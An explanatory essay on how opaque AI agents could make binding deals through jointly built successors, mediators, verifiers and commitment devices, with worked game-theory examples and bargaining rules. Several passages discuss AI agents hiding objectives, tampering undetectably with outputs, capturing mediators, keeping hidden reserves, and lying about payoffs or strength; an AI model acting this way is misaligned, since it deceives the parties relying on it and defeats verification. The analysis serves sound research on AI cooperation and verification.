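# Jointly designed successor agents and trusted intermediaries for cooperation between opaque AI systems

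## Why agents that cannot read each other might delegate

AI agents increasingly buy services, exchange information and do paid work for people and for other agents. Each side of such a deal would like to know what the other side's agent will do after agreeing, but usually has no way to find out. An *opaque agent* is one whose future behaviour others cannot work out by inspecting its code or its weights, the billions of numbers that a neural network learns in training. Two opaque agents may still be able to make a binding deal with outside help. They could build a new agent together and put it in charge, let a neutral party act for them, or have a neutral party check their claims and report back. People already use similar arrangements, such as company mergers, escrow accounts and arbitration.

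### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of a deal that both sides want and neither can rely on is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives a computing version of it. Two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open it than if neither does, but the best result for each is to keep its own disk closed while the other opens up. Call opening the disk "cooperate" and keeping it closed "defect". With simple numbers, and A's payoff written first, the game looks like this:

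| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A gains 1 by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) observes, each player destroys 2 units of the other's payoff to gain that 1. Both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each.

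Mutual defection is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A player who switches alone to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone to defecting goes from 2 to 3. Unlike mutual defection, however, it is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no player can do better without another doing worse. A promise to cooperate doesn't change this, because a player who breaks it while the other cooperates still gets 3. The game without outside help is called the *base game*.

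### Cooperation by reading code

If the players could read each other's source code, they would have a way to cooperate. Tennenholtz lets them submit computer programs instead of moves, and each program can compare the other's text with its own. Suppose both players submit the same one-line program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the players choose programs. Tennenholtz calls this a *program equilibrium*.

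The one-line program is fragile because adding a harmless comment to one copy makes the two copies defect against each other. Later work fixed this by having programs reason about each other instead of comparing text. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) presents agents that can cooperate without having identical code and that never cooperate with an opponent who defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls one simple design the canonical example of a program that relies on proofs. This program cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate when the length limit is large enough, which is surprising because each copy's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first.

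### Why this does not carry over to trained networks

All of this needs the text of a program to reveal what the program will do. It also needs the text that a player shows to be the program that actually runs. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption. In practice, they point out, an agent may only be able to query another as a black box, or may know little more than which company's models it belongs to. (Partial knowledge is worth something all the same. In their experiments, the more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation held up in equilibrium.)

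Developers do not write the weights of a large language model by hand, and there is not yet a general method for reading intentions from them. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä expects that advanced systems built with today's methods could be as messy and opaque as human brains, and adds that humans at least share an evolutionary history that adapted them to social life. Two AIs from different developers might have no comparable shared background.

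Interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside networks, has become less ambitious. Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how their team at Google DeepMind moved from reverse-engineering networks to narrower practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team used to aim at fully understanding a network's mechanisms. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less useful substitute for understanding its internals. Researchers test tools for finding hidden objectives by training a secret quirk into a model and seeing whether an auditor finds it more easily with the tool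 than without. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that success with planted quirks may not transfer to behaviour that arose naturally, and hidden objectives are presumably even harder to find in an agent with a financial stake in keeping them secret.

A party can also hand over one file of weights and run another. Customers of AI companies already have a mild version of this problem. As Song (2026) explains in *FlashProve-Next*, someone who pays for a named model over the internet cannot see whether the provider has swapped in a cheaper one. A customer can compare samples from the service with samples from the genuine weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey, reports a test of this kind with a median detection rate of 77.4%, using about ten samples per prompt, but the customer needs the genuine weights to run it. Special hardware can also sign a statement about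 which program it is running, called an *attestation*, but Song objects that this moves the trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware.

Cryptographic proofs avoid relying on the chip vendor, but they used to be very slow. The most efficient earlier system that Song knows of took roughly 71 to 93 times as long to prove a computation as an ordinary server takes to process the prompt. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but its guarantee is weaker because it covers only substitute models that behave substantially differently from the right one.

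That weakness matters more for deals than for billing. At its default settings, Song's system can accept a response in which just under half of the generated tokens (word fragments) break the agreed rule. This is good enough for catching a provider who wants to save money on computing, but a defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be one token long. The threshold can be lowered from a half to a tenth with about 6.6 times the proving work, but the system still doesn't guarantee that it will catch small tampering with the output.

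Even a perfect proof would only show which weights produced an answer, and nobody can read those weights. The proof also wouldn't cover the party's other activities. Leskelä raises the case of an agent that secretly changes something in the outside world and then makes itself fully readable.

### Trade or merge

Another approach does not require agents to read each other. In *trade or merge?*, a short message to the SL4 mailing list, Dai (2008) starts with two corporations that want to cooperate and can either trade or merge. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging removes some of these costs but raises agency costs, the costs of getting managers and staff to serve the owners rather than themselves.

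Dai argues that AIs face the same choice, but that the costs of merging differ. Trade between AIs has the same costs as before, and they recur for as long as the trading continues. To merge, two AIs would build a third that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical scores for how good each outcome is), then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The merged AI has no managers with ambitions of their own, so the perpetual agency costs disappear. The original AIs only need to check once, during construction, that the new AI will pursue the agreed goal. Dai writes that this "seems much easier" than verifying what source code an existing AI is running. If all this is right, Dai concludes, any society of AIs may merge voluntarily until only one is left.

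The remark in brackets is important, but Dai gives no argument for it. One possible argument is that an existing agent has a past and runs on hardware that its owner controls and could have prepared in advance, while a new agent that both sides assemble in a place they can both watch has neither problem. This helps the two sides verify which program is running, but it helps much less with predicting what the program will do. Dai's picture fits an AI whose goal is written somewhere in its source code, where an inspector could find it. If the new agent is a trained network, the two sides can watch every step of the training and still not know what goals it ended up with. Leskelä makes the related point that any delegate as complex as the party that appointed it may be no more transparent than that party.

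An invented example shows how reliable the inspection of a successor must be. Suppose A and B will play the game above 100 times. If they trade, and effective enforcement takes 0.3 from each agent's payoff per round, A nets 1.7 a round, or 170 in all. If they build a successor, and inspecting it takes 6 from A's total once, A nets 194 and is ahead of trading after 20 rounds. But suppose that with probability *p* the successor passes inspection and secretly serves B, leaving A with 0 in every round. A's expected total is then 200(1 − *p*) − 6. That beats trading only if *p* is below 12%, and if *p* is above 47% A would do better with no deal, since 100 rounds of mutual defection are worth 100. If B cheats in a trade, A can walk away after one bad round, but it can't do so once it has handed everything to a successor.

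### Which deal, and how it is kept

Somebody also has to choose the weights in Dai's weighted average, and A and B will want different ones. Choosing the weights is part of *bargaining*, which determines what deal the parties make. Merging is a tool for *enforcement*, which means ensuring that they keep the deal.

Better enforcement does not solve the bargaining problem, as a second result of Tennenholtz's shows. Some program equilibrium supports any outcome that the players can produce and that gives each of them at least what it could secure if the others set out to punish it. In the game above, that minimum is 1 each. Code-reading programs could therefore hold A and B to the even deal of 2, 2, or to a deal in which B always cooperates and A defects half the time, which gives A an average of 2.5 and B an average of 1. Neither player can gain by breaking either deal. Both deals are Pareto-optimal,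 as is everything in between, and being able to enforce them gives no reason to pick one over another. The *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if the talks fail, does set some limits. Here it is also 1 each, so B gains nothing from the lopsided deal and would presumably insist on more.

### Four kinds of help

Once the parties have settled on a deal, the means of keeping it differ in what the added party or mechanism does:

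- A *jointly built successor* takes over. A and B design and build it together, hand it control of their resources, and from then on it makes the moves.
- A *mediator* plays on behalf of whoever delegates to it, by a rule published in advance. In the trading simulation of *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), if both traders delegate, the mediator carries out the trade and neither can defect. If only one does, the mediator applies a fallback rule and the other trader acts freely. If neither does, they are back to an ordinary trade that nobody enforces. Delegating is a choice that each trader makes trade by trade.
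- A *verifier* checks a claim about an agent and reports the result, and it takes no action for anyone. Leskelä's arbitrator, a system with far more computing power than the agents it examines, is one proposal of this kind.
- A *commitment device* makes it impossible or costly to depart from a promised action, in a way that others can see. Leskelä's example is the driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws out the steering wheel. A deposit works too. If each player forfeits 1.5 for defecting, then defecting against a cooperator pays 1.5 instead of 3, defecting against a defector pays −0.5 instead of 1, and cooperating is the better move either way.

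Actual designs combine these roles. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system for hiring an agent that the client cannot inspect. The agent works inside a sealed program, the Airlock, and before each action it must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. The Airlock acts as a verifier by checking the proof, and as a commitment device by refusing to carry out any action without one. It also holds the payment and releases it when the agent proves that the job is done.

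Ciliberto and colleagues write that their scheme removes the need for the parties to trust the agent or each other, but still requires them to trust a small proof checker, the Airlock's open software, and the descriptions of what the agent's tools do in the world. The parties also rely on attestation to confirm which version of the Airlock is running, so by Song's reasoning they must trust the chip vendor too. Program equilibrium required similar trust from the start, since Tennenholtz's players can ignore each other's promises because a shared computer faithfully runs the programs they submit.

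Each step of a delegation, from agreeing on a successor's goals to building it, handing over resources and picking a device or a verifier, raises the question of whether the need for trust has gone away or moved to another object. Moving it can help, because a short program that anyone may inspect is easier to check than a stranger's neural network, and people can check it once and reuse the result for every agent. But a suitable object has to exist. Near the end of the message, Dai suggests that minds that cannot merge could rewrite themselves to share a common goal, with a trusted third party confirming that they have done it. It is unclear who would be the third party when only two such groups remain.

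## How a mediator changes the Prisoner's Dilemma

A mediator gives players in the Prisoner's Dilemma a third option besides cooperating and defecting. A player can *delegate*, and the mediator then picks that player's move by the published rule. The standard definition, from Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), deliberately keeps the mediator weak. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz specify in *Group Dominant Strategies* that it cannot redesign the game, fine anyone, forbid a move or force anyone to use it.

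### The game with a third option

In this version of the earlier disk-sharing game, players can delegate to a mediator. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates for both, and if only one delegates, it defects for that player. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

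The four cells at the bottom right are the base game, and the rest follow from the mediator's rule. For example, if A delegates and B cooperates without delegating, the mediator defects for A because only one player delegated, and A gets 3.

If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If B cooperates alone, A gets 3 from either choice, and if B defects, A gets 1 from either. Delegating is never worse than defecting and is sometimes better, so it *weakly dominates* defecting. It also *strictly dominates* cooperating alone, because it gives A more whatever B does (2 against 0 if B delegates, 3 against 2 if B cooperates alone, and 1 against 0 if B defects).

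The second half of the rule is needed to protect a lone delegator from exploitation. If the mediator cooperated for everyone who delegated, delegating would be the same as cooperating.

If both players delegate, each gets 2, and a player who withdraws alone gets at most 1. Mutual delegation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it is also Pareto-optimal. *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, a 2008 invited talk by Tennenholtz, uses the same rule with slightly different payoffs (4 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 6 for a lone defector while the other player gets 0). In that game mutual delegation is also a *strong equilibrium*, meaning that no group of players, including both together, can change its moves so that all its members gain. Mutual defection is not a strong equilibrium, because both players would do better if they switched together.

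Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show that delegation in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets an even stricter standard, which holds whatever the players outside a group do, with a mediator that only has to know who delegated. They add that the Prisoner's Dilemma is in a way the only game in which such a simple mediator can achieve this. In other games, a mediator would generally also have to see the moves of the players who didn't delegate.

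### Mutual defection is still an equilibrium

If B defects, A gets 1 whether it defects or delegates, and the same is true for B if A defects. Agents that all defect could therefore go on defecting even with a working mediator available. But mutual defection is fragile, because if B delegates with some probability *q* and otherwise defects, A gains *q* per round on average by delegating instead of defecting, and loses nothing when B defects.

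A sponsor with some money could remove the bad equilibrium. Tennenholtz describes a second type of mediator, whose only power is that the players believe its promises to pay them. Such promises can bring about an outcome at no cost exactly when the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium of the base game, so a sponsor would have to pay each player slightly more than 1 per round to cooperate, which is more than the player gains from mutual cooperation. Mutual delegation is an equilibrium of the mediated game, so a promise is enough to bring it about. Suppose the sponsor promises 0.1 to any player who delegates when the other does not. Delegating now beats defecting whatever the other player does, so both delegate and the sponsor never pays, though the players must believe that it could. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz prove a similar general result for mediators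 that can both play for others and promise payments.

### Dai's construction service

Dai's proposal that two AIs build a third and hand everything over to it has nearly the same structure. This became clear when Vladimir Slepnev, who posts online as cousin_it, asked Dai for a model that someone could code in Python that day. Slepnev wanted a tournament setting and two small programs that would merge in it. Both programs should want to agree, but neither should be able to establish this by analysing the other, and they should not rely on checking whether their source code was identical. Anything that needed real intelligence could be hard-coded. Slepnev insisted on a working model because he thought it was easy to overlook mistakes in informal arguments on this subject.

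Dai first answered by describing such a merger in words. When Slepnev pressed for something rigorous, Dai assumed a "joint secure construction service" that works like this:

1. Each player submits a program text.
2. The service builds one machine for each distinct text, so two identical texts produce a single machine.
3. Each player chooses whether to transfer its resources to the machine. If it does, the machine makes all of that player's moves.
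4. The machines, and any players who kept their resources, play the base game.

In equilibrium, both players submit the same program and transfer their resources. If both have done this, the program cooperates and each player gets 2. Otherwise it defects. If B submits a different text, or submits the agreed one but holds back its resources, A's machine defects and B gets at most 1. A takes no risk by transferring first, because if B's transfer never arrives, the machine defects, just as A would have done.

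The incentives are the same as in the mediated game, but here the players write the rule themselves and must submit identical text. The service resembles the one-line program that cooperates only with an identical copy of itself, except that the service compares the texts. As with that program, cooperation fails if the texts differ at all. The proof-based programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* avoid this problem, but they need access to their opponents' source code. Dai's service and a mediator are both attractive for opaque agents because nobody has to read A or B, and the players only have to understand the rule that will act for them.

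Dai conjectured that merging and reading each other's source code make the same deals possible. Slepnev and another participant then worked out a two-player version. In their simplified game, each player names a combination of moves for both players, plus a fallback for itself. If both name the same combination, they play it. Otherwise, each plays its fallback. This game supports the same payoffs as one between programs that read each other, provided the joint machine is allowed to randomise.

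Dai's proposal only partly meets Slepnev's demand. One could code the service in a few lines, but the proposal includes no programs that negotiate, so it doesn't explain how the players arrive at a common text. Dai acknowledged this, writing that the goal was to eliminate "courts, not bargaining". The proposal also relies on comparing texts, which Slepnev had wanted to avoid. The largest gap is probably that Dai assumes a service that builds exactly what a text specifies. That assumption is enough for a few lines of code, but not for the weights of a trained network, which neither player can read.

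### Which outcomes a mediator can support

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in any game where players move once and simultaneously, if a combination of moves is strictly better for every player than some Nash equilibrium, then some mediator can make that combination an equilibrium outcome. The paper also tests mediators on language models.

The proof uses a rule much like the one above. The mediator plays the preferred combination if everyone delegates, and otherwise plays the old equilibrium moves for those who did. If all the other players delegate, a player that stays out faces their equilibrium moves, and by the definition of a Nash equilibrium it can't get more than its equilibrium payoff against them. It does better by delegating, because the preferred combination gives it more than the equilibrium does.

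In this model the players also choose the mediator, by making proposals and voting on them. Each player's equilibrium strategy is to propose and approve only the agreed mediator, and to fall back on the old equilibrium if another mediator wins. No player gains by backing a different mediator, because nobody else would use it. The model still leaves the choice among possible deals to bargaining. Tewolde and colleagues say that finding a good rule can be considered the critical task, and that universal defection remains an equilibrium in their social dilemmas too.

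*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a broader result for two players without a shared mediator. Each player may choose its own commitment device or play the game as it stands. In the paper's example, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma and can each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant, as delegating was in the earlier case. This works only because the lawyers know each other's types, which is roughly the knowledge that opaque agents lack.

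The theorem is that, with a rich enough set of devices, a pair of average payoffs can be reached in equilibrium if the players can jointly produce it and it gives each of them at least the same minimum as in program equilibrium. Folk theorems for repeated games give the same set of payoffs, but here the players meet only once.

Conditional commitments can be circular. If A commits to matching B's move and B commits to doing the opposite of A's, no pair of moves satisfies both. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting each player's commitment device respond to the other player's choice of device rather than to the resulting move.

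Some games also need a shared source of randomness. In one example, each player can fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, they get nothing. No single pair of moves gives both players more than 2, so the theorem in *CoopEval*, which compares single combinations of moves, does not help. Taking turns at the 10 would give each player 5 on average, but they play only once. If each player randomizes independently, the best equal average is 3.125 each, because sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish.

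The players can get 5 each on average with a lottery that neither controls. Each secretly picks heads or tails, and A takes the 10 if the picks match, while B takes it if they don't. As long as one player picks at random, the other can't shift the odds. The picks have to be simultaneous, because a player who saw the other's pick first could choose the winner. A mediator can toss a coin instead, but then the players have to trust its coin as well as its rule.

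These results assume that the players know each other's payoffs. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends them to players with private information, but the payoffs players reach must also be *incentive compatible*, meaning that no player gains by acting as if it had different information. This requirement can rule out efficient deals. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives examples in which players can recover efficiency if they can reveal their information conditionally, but not if they can only disclose it unconditionally. Opaque agents might struggle to make either kind of disclosure credible.

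With three or more players, groups can also defect together. *Freaky unfairness* gives an example in which three players each nominate someone, and anyone with two nominations wins $300, which the winner can share. If the three agree to take $100 each, any two of them can instead nominate one of their pair and take $150 each. Every other split has the same problem, because some pair always receives less than the full $300 and could take all of it. Tennenholtz's positive result therefore covers "balanced" games, in which, roughly, some division of the gains leaves no group able to do better alone. Every balanced game that is also symmetric has a mediator under which delegation withstands defection by any group and total payoffs are as high as possible.

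The punishing fallback also does more harm in larger groups. If nine agents delegate and a tenth refuses, the rule in the proof makes the mediator play the bad equilibrium for all nine. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) proposes a gentler rule. Each player submits the move it would have made and says whether it delegates. If at least two delegate, the mediator looks for an outcome that improves the delegators' joint welfare and gives each of them at least what the submitted moves would have given it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit "defect" and delegate, and the mediator then has them cooperate.

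### A mediator that the other side controls

So far the players have trusted the mediator. Now suppose there is a probability *e* that B secretly controls it, in which case it cooperates for A and defects for B. If both players delegate, A gets 2 from an honest mediator and 0 from one that B controls, for an average of 2(1 − *e*). If A defects while B delegates, A gets 1 in either case. Delegating is therefore at least as good for A as defecting only if 2(1 − *e*) is at least 1, which means *e* can be at most one half.

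The limit on *e* depends heavily on how bad it is to be exploited. It equals (R − P)/(R − S), where R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection and S from cooperating against a defector. The limit of one half in the example above would fall to one tenth if exploitation left A with −8 instead of 0. With Tennenholtz's payoffs, the limit is three quarters.

If the mediator is certain to be honest, A loses nothing by delegating against a defector. With a probability *e* of capture, delegating against a defector gives A 1 if the mediator is honest and 0 if it is captured. The average is 1 − *e*, less than the 1 that A gets by defecting, so A needs some confidence that B will delegate. If an honest mediator would find B delegating with probability *q* and defecting the rest of the time, delegating gives A an average of (1 − *e*)(1 + *q*). This is at least 1 only if *q* is at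 least *e*/(1 − *e*). A must therefore think B at least 11% likely to delegate if the risk of capture is 10%, at least 33% likely if it is 25%, and certain to delegate if it is 50%. Even a small risk of capture makes mutual defection more stable, because a slight chance that the other player will delegate is no longer enough to make delegating worthwhile.

A can at least detect this kind of capture if it can see its own payoff. An honest mediator never leaves a delegator with less than 1, so if A delegates and gets 0, the mediator has broken its rule. In a single deal, A finds out too late. Over 100 rounds, A could delegate until the first 0 and defect from then on. If a captured mediator cheats in the first round, A ends up with 99, compared with 100 from defecting throughout and 200 from delegating to an honest mediator. Delegating therefore has the higher expected payoff unless capture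 is about 99% likely. However, this example assumes equal stakes in every round. If the stakes varied, a more patient B would wait for an unusually valuable deal before exploiting A.

### What the model takes for granted

A player who delegates has to give up the move completely. If B could delegate and then override the mediator's choice, B could let the mediator cooperate for A and then defect. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz rule this out for their more powerful mediators by assuming that everyone plays through the mediator, which might sit on a router that all messages pass through. An AI that hands over its main account but keeps a hidden reserve has not delegated in this sense.

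The mediator also has to run the rule it published. Capture or a bug could prevent this, and even an error that favoured neither side could leave a delegator exploited. Cryptography can do some of the mediator's work, which changes what the players have to trust.

Finally, the payoff table has to include everything the players can do. In the disk-sharing game, B could open its own disk as agreed and then fill A's with junk. If this raised B's payoff by 1 and lowered A's by 2, A would get 0 and B would get 3, the same as if B had captured the mediator. But the mediator would have followed its rule, so inspecting it would reveal nothing wrong.

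## Agreeing on the successor's goals: the value handshake

A mediator or a construction service can enforce a deal between two agents, but the agents must still choose the deal. If they are building a successor, they must agree on its goals. A *value handshake* is an agreement between agents with different goals to create, or become, an agent that pursues a compromise between those goals.

The writer Scott Alexander explains the idea with two superintelligences, AIs far more capable than humans. One wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other into thumbtacks. Either could lose a war, and even the winner would have spent resources on weapons and might end up too weak to resist a third party. The loser might also destroy as much as it could. A treaty that gave each side half the universe would avoid all this, but Alexander thinks that superintelligences that trusted each other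 could do better. If both agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war, they can both rewrite themselves as a single agent that aims for paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. This agent could use each resource for whatever it suits best, without trading, and a third party would face the combined strength of both sides.

A 60-40 mix could mean that paperclips get 60% of the resources, a weight of 0.6 in the new agent's goals, or a 60% chance of all the resources. Which of these deals the agents should want depends on how they value resources.

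### What the weights mean

The usual argument for giving a successor a weighted sum of goals is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, present it as a result about an agent that acts for two principals, the parties whose interests it serves. If the principals have the same beliefs about what each possible policy would lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximises the expected value of

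w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the principals' utility functions, and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights that add up to 1.

The proof represents each policy as a point, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. The agent can choose between policies at random, so if it can reach two points, it can reach every point on the line between them, which makes the region of reachable points convex. A straight line can therefore be drawn through any point on the region's upper right edge with the whole region on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights. So suitable weights exist for every efficient deal, but the theorem gives no way to choose among them.

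The weights also have no definite meaning until the parties agree on a scale for their utility functions. These functions record how an agent chooses between gambles. If A is indifferent between 50 paperclips for certain and a coin toss for 100 or nothing, then the score for 50 must lie halfway between the other two scores. Multiplying all of A's scores by ten leaves A's choices unchanged, so no observation of A could show which scale is right. But it changes the weighted sum as much as multiplying A's weight by ten would. The parties could agree to score the outcome without a deal as 0 and the best outcome each could hope for as 1, but this is a convention, and the same weights would produce a different deal under a different one.

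Suppose the scale is settled and a successor has 100 units of resources to divide between A's goal and B's goal. If both utilities are linear, so that each extra unit is worth as much as the last, the successor maximises *wx* + (1 − *w*)(100 − *x*), where *x* is the amount for A's goal and *w* is A's weight. Moving one unit from B's goal to A's changes the total by 2*w* − 1. This is positive if *w* is even slightly above one half, so the successor gives all 100 units to A's goal.

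Diminishing returns make the division less lopsided. If each party's utility is the square root of what its goal receives, the best division is proportional to the squares of the weights. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have squares of 0.36 and 0.16, so A's goal gets about 69% of the resources. The share equals the weight only with logarithmic utilities, where each doubling of resources is worth the same.

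| Utility of resources | A's share at weight 0.5 | At weight 0.55 | At weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | any split | 100% | 100% |
| Square root | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| Logarithmic | 50% | 55% | 60% |

### A lottery over weights

With linear utilities, no weight reliably produces a 60-40 division. At a weight of exactly one half, the successor is indifferent between all divisions, and at any other weight everything goes to one goal.

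Dai ran into a similar problem in a follow-up to the 2008 message about merging. Suppose one AI's only goal is for at least 60% of the universe to become paperclips, and another's is for at least 60% of it to become staples. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half each. A successor that gave equal weight to both goals would pursue whichever was slightly more likely to succeed. If the AIs can tell in advance which goal that is, the AI with the other goal will refuse to merge.

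To solve this, Slepnev proposes that the parties bargain over a lottery. They agree on a probability for each possible set of weights, draw one set, and build the successor with it. In the linear example, there could be a 60% chance that the successor serves only A and a 40% chance that it serves only B, so A expects 60 units and B expects 40. Dai's two AIs could toss a fair coin, which would give each a 50% chance of complete success.

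Neither party should be able to rig the draw. They could adapt the heads-or-tails game from the commitment folk theorem. Each would pick a digit, and A's goal would be chosen if the last digit of the sum is between 0 and 5.

They also have to give up their resources before the draw, because the loser will want to back out. In Dai's example, country A has a 90% chance of winning a war against country B, and the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead. But if nothing binds A after a losing roll, A will go to war anyway, and its overall chance of taking over B rises from 90% to 99%.

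A lottery is wasteful when the parties have diminishing returns. With square-root utilities, a 60% chance of all 100 units is worth 6 to A, and B's 40% chance is worth 4. A guaranteed 60-40 split is worth about 7.7 to A and 6.3 to B. Slepnev's remedy is therefore best kept for cases like the linear one, where the weighted sum leaves a tie.

### From a fallback to a deal

Bargaining theory usually starts instead from what each party would get without a deal and picks an outcome, which then determines the weights.

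Suppose A and B both have linear utilities and will fight if the talks fail. A would win with 60% probability, the war would destroy 20 of the 100 units, and the winner would take the rest. A's disagreement payoff is then 0.6 × 80 = 48, and B's is 32. Both prefer a deal to war if it gives A between 48 and 68 units.

The *Nash bargaining solution* is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. Here the product is (*x* − 48)(68 − *x*), which is largest when A gets 58 and B gets 42, so each gains 10 compared with war. The parties' utilities don't have to be on a common scale, because multiplying A's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten and doesn't change which deal is best. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. That maximum is 20 for both parties, so this rule also gives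 A 58.

Neither rule produces Alexander's 60-40 mix. If war would destroy half the resources, A gets 55, and if it would destroy everything, A gets 50. A's better odds increase its share less when war would destroy more. For these two parties, dividing resources in proportion to the odds of victory matches the Nash solution only if war destroys nothing, in which case they gain nothing by avoiding it.

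With square-root utilities and the same war, the Nash solution gives A about 59 units. A successor with a weight of about 0.55 on A's goal would produce this division. The parties can calculate that weight once they know the deal, so nobody has to propose it.

The two solutions can also disagree. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) sets out the axioms behind them. Both solutions leave no deal that is better for everyone, treat the parties alike, and are unaffected by changes in the scale of a party's utilities. Nash's solution also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the outcome to stay the same if the parties lose options they would not have chosen anyway. Kalai and Smorodinsky replace this with the requirement that a party not end up worse off because its own prospects improved.

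Suppose both parties would get nothing without a deal, and A has no use for more than 50 of the 100 units. Under Nash's rule they split the resources evenly, as they would if A could use all 100. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the most A could hope for is 50 and the most B could hope for is 100, so each gets two thirds of its maximum, about 33 for A and 67 for B. Gupta and colleagues observe that no axiom is universally accepted, so the parties may have to bargain over which rule to use before they can apply it.

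### What an opaque agent can misreport

Both rules require facts that perhaps only an opaque agent knows, and it can often gain by lying about them. The table shows three profitable lies. The top row uses the war example. In the other two, both parties would get nothing without a deal, and the liar faces a truthful party with linear utility.

| What the agent reports | Truth | Lie | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
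| A's payoff from war (Nash) | 48 | 58 | A gets 63 instead of 58 |
| B's utility function (Nash) | Square root | Linear | B gets 50 instead of 33 |
| The most A can use (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | 50 | 100 | A gets 50 instead of 33 |

If each party exaggerates its payoff from war by more than 10, their claims add up to more than 100, so no deal appears possible even though one would save them 20 units.

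A cleverer rule would not solve this. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) studies two parties who know everything about the possible agreements but not how well the other would do without one (its disagreement payoff). Both know that some agreement beats having none. Suppose that they can trade off gains one for one, as when they can pay each other money, and that every combination of disagreement payoffs is possible. Then under any rule that always leads to an efficient deal, a party's expected payoff cannot depend on its disagreement payoff. When the disagreement payoffs are statistically independent, this is because weak parties would also claim to be strong if the claim brought better terms and never led to a breakdown. Van Damme and Lang show that the result also holds when the payoffs are correlated, which they call far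 from obvious.

Private information about strength is a serious problem for a handshake that gives each side value in proportion to its strength. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of value. B would get 32 from a war, while A would get either 60 or 20, and only A knows which. To be sure that A accepts, B must offer at least 60, which leaves B with at most 40. If B offers 20 instead, B keeps 80 if A is weak but gets only 32 if A is strong and fights. The low offer is better for B on average unless B is more than 83% sure that A is strong. So B would often be right to risk a war that both sides would prefer to avoid.

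The alternative is to verify A's strength. Slepnev suggests that B could promise A a larger share if an agreed procedure confirms A's hidden advantage, and write that promise into the successor while A watches. One critic replied that A weakens its advantage just by telling B it exists. Another pointed out that both sides would have to reveal their secrets to a neutral arbiter before bargaining.

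Lies about preferences may be less damaging. Bargaining theorists widely accept that a more risk-averse party gets worse terms, which is why B gains by claiming linear utility in the table. But Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, argue that this relationship is highly fragile, so an agent may not always know which lie would help. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analyses a game in which two agents dividing several goods can each report any utility function with non-increasing returns. For a class of rules that includes both solutions above, one equilibrium outcome is the division the agents would reach by trading honestly in a market with equal budgets. Lying can therefore still lead to a reasonable deal, though it may erase differences that the rule would have respected if both agents had been honest. Restricting what agents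 can report does not remove the incentive to lie, since *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) proves that Nash bargaining remains open to manipulation even if the only possible utilities are 0 and 1.

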